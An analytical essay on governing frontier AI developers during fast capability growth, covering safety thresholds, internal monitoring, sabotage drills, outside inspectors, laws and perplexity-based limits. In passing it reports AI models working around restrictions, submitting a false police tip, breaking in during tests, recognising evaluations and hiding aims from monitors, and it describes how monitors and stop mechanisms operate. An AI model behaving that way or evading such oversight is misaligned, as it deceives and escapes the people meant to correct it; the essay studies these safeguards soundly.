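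Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage both improvisation and control. On American aircraft carriers, a young and constantly changing crew lands jets about a minute apart on a moving deck, close to fuel and weapons. The researchers reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that rank governs the routine, but that at the busiest moments whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In a well-known story from the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The officers sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and publicly commended the sailor the next day.

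The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, including false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, and signs that the military had often failed to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth, even though the absence of accidental nuclear war should have made this an easy case for the Berkeley group. Luck can explain much of a clean safety record, as it did at NASA before 1986.

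### Which conditions survive fast growth

The carriers had conditions that made reliability possible, and not all of them would survive rapid growth in AI capabilities.

| Condition | On an aircraft carrier | At a frontier developer during fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Crews land aircraft thousands of times on a deployment | Ordinary use repeats constantly, but each handover of research to a new model is different |
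| Stable technology | Aircraft and procedures change over years | Every few weeks or months there is a new model |
| Fast feedback | Everyone sees within seconds whether a landing worked | Crashes show at once, but a hidden fault may take months to find |
| Freedom to report | A junior sailor can stop a landing and win praise for admitting a mistake | Depends on the company and the law |

Technology that grows fast is by definition not stable, and the lack of stability also weakens repetition and feedback. A developer that releases models more often gets more practice at releasing them, but less of what it learns from each model applies to the next. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip that Claude had submitted. If a developer released a new model every nine days, it would release eight successors before anyone learned of such a fault.

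A developer could deliberately keep the same logging, permissions and incident drills through many generations of models, so that its staff at least know those well. Similarly, an aircraft carrier can take on a new type of plane without changing the rule that anyone may stop a landing. Keeping these things stable would help the developer's staff notice trouble and stop it, though it wouldn't help them predict how a new model will behave.

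Freedom to report is probably the easiest condition to preserve, because it doesn't depend on the pace of progress, but it still needs protection. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company by threatening to take back shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms. California's SB 53 now protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.

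### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In December 2023 the team published the first weak-to-strong experiments, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues later handed over to AI agents.

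In May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right, and that the company had much more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

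Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and OpenAI's board set up a safety committee. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, left for Anthropic in August. In October OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on preparing for very advanced AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. But OpenAI continued its alignment research, and its 2025 study with Apollo Research on covert actions is among the better work in the field.

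The end of the team is evidence about OpenAI's commitment, but not about whether four years was a realistic estimate. Nobody worked on the problem for four years with the promised computing power, and the original deadline, July 2027, has not yet passed. The evidence about commitment is also somewhat ambiguous, because Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and that quarrel might have broken up the team even if OpenAI had been committed to its work.

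Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the share of its computing power set aside for safety would have shrunk. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and its spending on compute was growing about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, the pledged amount would equal about 5% of the company's computing power after one year and 0.1% after four. In a company growing this fast, a fixed safety budget soon becomes a very small share of the total without anyone deciding to cut it.

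### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also said that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood" (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026), so his complaint is mainly about what the company does and only partly about what it believes.

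Neither company had answered requests for comment when Fortune published *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), though Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and wrote that the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. In October Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy of setting a standard for rivals to follow. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei cited the company's decisions to hold back its Mythos model for four months and to turn away companies under Chinese state control.

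By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. Robinson's job gives his criticism some weight, because safety reports pass information from the people who run the tests to everyone else, and at NASA the mention of temperature disappeared at that step. But calling the culture "broken" doesn't identify a particular risk that OpenAI hid or misjudged.

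Employees who resign in protest are more likely to speak publicly than contented colleagues who stay, so public statements over-represent their views. Employees who stay also have a reason to be reassuring, particularly when their shares are about to become valuable, as they were at Anthropic. Neither group's opinion can replace a record of which problems staff reported and what managers did about them.

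### How far the comparison holds

The closest parallel to NASA's waivers is a change Anthropic made in February 2026. The Straits Times reports that the company removed from its safety policy a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, citing less cautious rivals. Both organisations relaxed a limit when it might have stopped them. But Anthropic changed its policy openly, while the officials in charge of Challenger's launch had never heard of the constraint that NASA had waived.

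Nearly the same arithmetic applies to AI releases as to the shuttle's safe returns. A developer that has released 24 models without a disaster has learned very little about whether the risk of each is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. It can learn more from the break-ins during the 2026 tests, just as NASA could learn more from the damaged seals than from the landings. The burden of proof also matters, as it did at NASA. A developer that requires its safety staff to prove a model dangerous will usually release the model, because such proof rarely exists in advance.

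The gap Feynman found between managers' and engineers' views of risk applies less well to AI. NASA's managers thought the shuttle was extremely safe, whereas Anthropic's leaders say publicly that the risk from AI is large. Normalisation of deviance describes people who come to see a risk as small, so it doesn't describe those leaders well. It is a more plausible worry with smaller faults, such as a model working around a restriction, because staff may see these every week without any harm following.

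The space shuttle and AI also differ as technologies. NASA recovered most of its boosters and could measure the damage to their seals. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, so the result may not show how it will behave in use. However, developers can record and replay everything a model does, while NASA's engineers couldn't see the seals during a flight. Each shuttle flight also used much the same design, so engineers had years to get used to its faults. A new AI model may prompt developers to re-examine old assumptions, or it may bring so many new problems that nobody returns to the old ones.

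A more general difficulty is that people study Challenger because it exploded. Many organisations accept small departures from their standards for years without a disaster, and these cases get little attention. Nobody has counted the real figures, but suppose for illustration that 1% of all organisations suffer a disaster, and that 90% of those had ignored warnings, compared with 60% of the rest. Organisations that ignore warnings would then have a 1.5% chance of disaster, compared with 0.25% for the others. Ignoring warnings would make disaster about six times as likely, yet more than 98% of the organisations that did it would avoid one. Studies of aircraft carriers have the opposite bias, because researchers chose the carriers for their success.

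A fair comparison has to include the times AI companies stopped, because looking only at disasters repeats the mistake of the shuttle managers who looked only at flights with damaged seals. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and resumed under tighter controls. On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By contrast, NASA never grounded the shuttle over its seals before Challenger, even after one had failed completely.

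## Thresholds set in advance and outside inspection

NASA decided how much seal damage to accept after it had found the damage, when a strict limit would have stopped flights. A developer can avoid that position by deciding what it will do about a dangerous capability before any of its models has it. In such an "if-then commitment", the developer specifies a capability, a test for it and the safeguards it will apply if a model passes the test. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it can reliably block requests for such help.

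People can agree on a commitment like this without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects slow progress gives up little by promising expensive safeguards for a capability they think is far off. The commitment can also settle in advance who has to prove what, a question that mattered the night before Challenger's launch.

The test has to give its warning early enough for the safeguards to be ready. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and the warning comes two doublings of software quality before the danger. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, the developer has nine months and finishes with three to spare. At ten times that pace, it has 27 days and finishes about five months late, unless it stops training until the safeguard is ready. During fast growth, a threshold therefore needs either a much wider margin or a promise to stop training.

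### What counts as automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with a threshold for automated AI research. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

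| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Models could replace any team improving AI at Google at similar cost, or have made progress substantially faster than in the past |
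| What becomes due | Logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, ambitious security research, and published risk reports with outside review | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security against theft, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
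| How it can change | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The advisory group can recommend updates | The company reviews it periodically |

Some of these thresholds would be triggered very late. If software became twice as good every 4.5 months in 2024, at five times that pace it would do so every 27 days. Even if "several months" means only three, software would by then be about ten times as good as when the acceleration began. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, but that one depends on someone recognising such an agent when it appears.

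OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI lists security against theft as the safeguard for this level. It says it should also have made significant progress by then on the safety research and security it will need for the higher threshold, but doesn't specify how much is enough.

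### From test to decision

To tell whether it has crossed its threshold, Anthropic would have to check two things. Full replacement of its researchers is easier to rule out, since AI did 26% of the company's research and development by itself in August 2026. To check whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would have to compare it with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean two years' progress in one, or about an 81-fold gain.

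METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has about doubled, which is right at the threshold, but its range of 1.3 to 3 times extends well to either side. Developers also had some help from AI in the earlier period that METR used for comparison. Anthropic would still have to judge how much of the increase came from automation and how much from extra chips and staff, which no test can settle with a simple pass or fail.

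Anthropic had already faced this difficulty in February, when Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as crossing the threshold would have required. This is a sensible way to handle a weak test because the safeguard no longer depends on the test's result, though it is harder to do when the safeguard is expensive.

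Anthropic's staff draft a risk report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development continues. After that, they send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway.

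Anthropic therefore evaluates itself, partly in public. It must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for an outside review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements but not confidential details. They can't overrule the decision. The mandatory review also depends on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed the threshold, which is the judgment an outsider would most want to check.

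Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, but the company promises to delay development as needed in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Neither situation applies when several developers are close together and their safeguards vary. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it did announce a six-week delay in November, though it did so voluntarily and not because of a threshold.

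### How Anthropic's promise changed

The commitment used to be much firmer. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it said it was maintaining a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards went into the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone, again citing competition from less careful rivals.

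In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to grade itself against a public list of safety goals. In April it added a power for the trust to request outside reviews. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the new documents as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

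GovAI is right about honesty, but the change removed the part of the commitment that would have mattered most. A promise to wait for safeguards has an effect only when they are late, and Anthropic is now free to go ahead in that case. Outsiders will learn more about the decision than they would have before, so a bad one may have worse consequences for the company.

In July Anthropic also narrowed the threshold itself. If AI tools make progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress are running out, Anthropic no longer counts this as dramatic acceleration, since the trend would probably continue rather than speed up. That reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to detect an intelligence explosion. But whatever the overall pace, people would still be handing over research to AI and losing their own understanding of it, and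 they could hand over much of it before AI had replaced every researcher.

An older revision is more relevant to fast growth. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for an assessment every three months. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It still required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The current policy schedules risk reports mainly by the calendar. The table compares these rules, counting only software gains.

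| When the developer checks | Growth between checks at today's pace | Growth between checks at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |
| Every 6 months | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| After every fourfold gain | Fourfold, every 9 months | Fourfold, every 27 days |

If growth is fast, a model could pass several thresholds between six-monthly checks. Anthropic is partly protected against this because it must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A trigger tied to growth would adjust automatically, but only if people could finish each assessment in under 27 days, which is less than the 30 days Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment.

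### What happened when OpenAI reached a threshold

The only instruction in OpenAI's framework for its highest level, called Critical, is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards were.

Nearly 16 months later, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures it then took, some of which were also a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. Besides the two-week pause in training, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. It allowed Astra's training and tests to continue only in more strictly isolated environments, and many stayed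 paused until staff had moved them there. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

The threshold affected the company's conduct, at what OpenAI calls great cost, which counts against the view that such frameworks are only for show. But if-then commitments are supposed to be worked out in advance, and OpenAI did much of that work in the 25 days between suspecting the danger and confirming it. At ten times today's pace, software would have improved about 3.5-fold in those 25 days if training had continued. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were specified well enough for work to go on.

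A threshold is relatively easy to apply in cybersecurity, because a model either finds a working attack on a well-defended system or doesn't. Automated research has no equally clear test, and the 2025 text leaves the safeguards for Critical self-improvement unspecified too.

### Models in use before release

Safeguards that apply only at release would miss much of an intelligence explosion, because a developer can use a model for research as soon as it is trained. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. At ten times today's pace, software would improve about 470-fold in four months, so outsiders would be inspecting a model far behind the one the developer was using for research.

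Internal use is also where some faults first appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This supports a cautious internal trial before release, but the trial also needs safeguards, because people inside the company use the model before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

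Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training run or internal use that involved tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for its stronger models. Programs inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI systems that use more computing power to investigate them. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

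In November OpenAI described a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI also said that training would take place offline, and that work would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had got online. The automatic stop matters more than the 35-second one, because with ordinary alerts nearly all the delay comes before anyone gives the command. Even an hour's delay would be a great improvement on the 72 days Anthropic took to find the false police tip, provided the monitoring recognises the problem.

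### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of automated research that companies could track. Some measure how far AI has taken over research, and others measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets.

| Indicator | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | How close models are to doing research alone |
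| 2. Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the work |
| 3. Drills in which an AI system tries to sabotage research | How often the company's monitoring would catch it |
| 4. Tests for misaligned conduct | How much checking models need |
| 5. Computing power needed for a fixed result | How fast software is improving |
| 6. Staff surveys on productivity | Which kinds of research AI speeds up most |
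| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How much depends on AI advice |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | How much of it goes on checking AI work |
| 9. Defects in AI work, by level of review | Whether review is keeping up |
| 10. Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Whether enough people remain to oversee the work |
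| 12. How the company uses its computing power | Whether more of it goes to running AI researchers |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour |
| 14. What AI systems may do without approval | How much autonomy they have |

The first and sixth indicators could help determine whether safety research is falling behind. If staff who train new models report that AI makes them four times as fast, and safety staff report that it makes them only twice as fast, a developer would have reason to move chips or people to safety research, even if both figures were somewhat inflated.

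Several indicators make sense only together. For example, a rise in recorded subversion attempts could mean that models are behaving worse or that monitoring has improved, and the results of sabotage drills help distinguish between the two. If monitoring catches 80% of the drills and finds 12 real attempts in a quarter, about 15 real attempts probably took place, assuming they are no harder to detect than staged ones. If monitoring catches 95% of the drills and finds 14 real attempts the next quarter, the estimate is still about 15, and the apparent increase comes from better detection. The assumption that real attempts are no harder to detect is a big one, because a model that hides its own aims may be subtler than one following instructions to cause trouble.

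Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge companies will be reluctant to publish some of these figures. They suggest that governments collect the most revealing ones confidentially, including those on AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the use of computing power, and perhaps publish only industry totals.

Companies have begun to publish a few indicators, but they define them differently. According to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, OpenAI reports that its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Taken literally, that would put AI's share of the work at 75%, compared with 26% at Anthropic a month earlier. But Anthropic counts only work that AI completes with high-level supervision, so the figures don't show that OpenAI is further ahead. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common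 measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering research inside a company. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law does not specify which indicators the summary must contain.

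SB 53 also exposes developers to fines of up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. This gives the voluntary commitments some legal force, but a developer can lawfully change its framework, including any threshold it finds inconvenient, before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office will oversee developers. The European Union's code of practice is more detailed about risk assessment. Developers that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, use outside evaluators in many cases and report to the EU's AI Office. But most duties in the AI Act, which the code helps developers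 follow, apply when a model is put on the market. The Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely internally may not be covered if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that only designs other models is "essential" to the resulting product.

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examined the American and European rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) and found three weaknesses. The rules' scope is ambiguous enough for some internal systems to escape them. Compliance checks assess a system at one moment, but a company may keep changing it. And regulators depend on information that only the company has. The second weakness gets worse as progress speeds up, because a quarterly summary may describe a model that the company stopped using weeks before. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that existing reporting rules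 either don't adequately cover automated research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

Companies can also satisfy the law with less than their own policies contain. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Californian and European rules, and OpenAI (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, but not from self-improvement, which has its own thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

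### Inspectors inside the companies

The laws leave regulators dependent on what companies tell them, so Chan and colleagues suggest requiring independent evaluators to test models before companies use them internally, or placing auditors inside the companies. American nuclear plants already have resident government inspectors. Two AI developers have voluntarily started something similar.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed scope of work. The four publish independently, though OpenAI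 can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access like this helps with the worst weakness of self-grading. Without waiting for a release, METR's staff could see whether Anthropic's pace had doubled, how much of the increase came from automation, and whether the company's published account left out an awkward result. Because METR works with both companies, it could also compare their indicators using one set of definitions. The four organisations OpenAI chose specialise in different methods, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem.

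The limits on publication are reasonable, because a report on a weakness could help attackers or reveal a trade secret, but they matter more when growth is fast. If software were improving at ten times today's pace and OpenAI asked for a 30-day delay, software would improve more than fourfold before the public read the findings. Redactions could also remove the measurements readers need most, such as how quickly the next model is improving. An evaluator can tell readers when it thinks a redaction has made a report misleading, but only if its agreement allows that.

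The six METR staff also can't read everything that millions of AI agents produce. Anthropic's search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts, so the staff will have to rely on automated tools, some of which may be Anthropic's own. They can concentrate on the few decisions with the largest consequences, such as when to let a new model work on its successor, and check a random sample of the rest.

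A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, but METR has no such power over Anthropic. If METR's staff concluded that automated research had passed Anthropic's threshold, they could tell the company's managers and eventually the public, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether to continue training.

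## Limits on pace, pauses and emergency plans

An inspector can report that a developer has passed its own threshold, but slowing the developer down requires a mechanism and someone with the authority to use it. Companies and politicians proposed several such mechanisms in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The US government has also made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days.

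| Brake | What it limits | What applies or lifts it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer | Frontier development in general | Applies if other leading developers verifiably slow or stop. Nobody has settled what lifts it | Not settled |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How capable AI may be relative to people | Applies at a shared threshold. Proof of adequate safeguards lifts it | Not settled |
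| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The speed of capability growth | A government requirement | Government evaluators inside companies |
| US order of June 2026 | Access to two models | A government decision | The Commerce Department |

Limiting the pace of AI progress can make up for slow responses. If progress became ten times as fast, nine months of warning would shrink to 27 days. Holding progress to today's pace would preserve the nine months, even if nobody learned to build safeguards any faster.

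### A pause that depends on everyone else

According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Anthropic's offer specifies none of this, though the company promised research on ways to verify that others have stopped.

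Five developers could each make Anthropic's promise sincerely and all keep going, because each would be waiting for the other four. A common starting date would solve this, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Amodei (2026) therefore writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination need government support. He proposes that evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democracies then agree on standards and limits, and that their governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders confirming it, not halting training.

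A company can pause alone without any of this, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Anthropic had argued in June that such a pause would accomplish much less, because it would mostly change which company leads. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company has an interest in describing its sacrifice as large, but losing ground to rivals is plausible, and it explains why both companies now want rules that bind their rivals too.

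### Limits measured by perplexity

Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

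To measure capability they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

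(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a model that gave each token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

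Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The loss is 1.04 for the weaker model in the example and 0.69 for the better one. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for the stage when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems.

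Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he admits that he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse. He therefore wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for the programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

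There may be little time to agree on that limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI concedes its test text is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the faster fall is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation.

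### What a perplexity limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI by publishing the same curve for Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game the limit, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

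Loss leaves out much of a model's capability because it describes the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught it to reason through problems or write working programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit on loss set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted most of the progress of those years.

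In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate how much a limit would slow AI progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies, a limit would stretch a year's progress to about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. That delay would be useful at today's pace, but if AI improved ten times as fast, the same progress would take only about ten weeks even with the limit.

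Even that may be too hopeful, because a company that could not improve pretraining would spend more on everything else. Kaplan warns that relying on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which sometimes includes cheating that nobody has noticed. A developer could also stop the stage it calls pretraining just short of the limit and continue the same work under another name.

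Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a page equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, a loss of 0.70 per token for the first equals 0.54 for the second. The second then appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but each company also tests on its own private code. An outside body would need to test every model on the same secret text, and replace the text if it leaked into anyone's training data.

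Perplexity still has one advantage over most capability tests, which can only be run once the model exists. Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well before training it, so they can see that a planned run would cross a limit and change the plan before spending money on the run. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A combination would be harder to evade than a limit on loss alone, provided that the other measurements cover reinforcement learning.

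### A speed limit in law

The draft SAFE AI Act would let a regulator in the Commerce Department require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, instead of setting a ceiling on them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the draft's other provisions. The regulator could block dangerous models, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Chan and colleagues also suggest that policymakers consider capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

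Officials could set a speed limit without knowing which level of capability is dangerous. This is a considerable advantage because nobody has predicted well which abilities appear at which level. A speed limit would also keep the steps between models small, so people could learn from survivable failures. But it would need a measure of capability that covers models used only inside a company, and it would delay a dangerous capability without making it safer.

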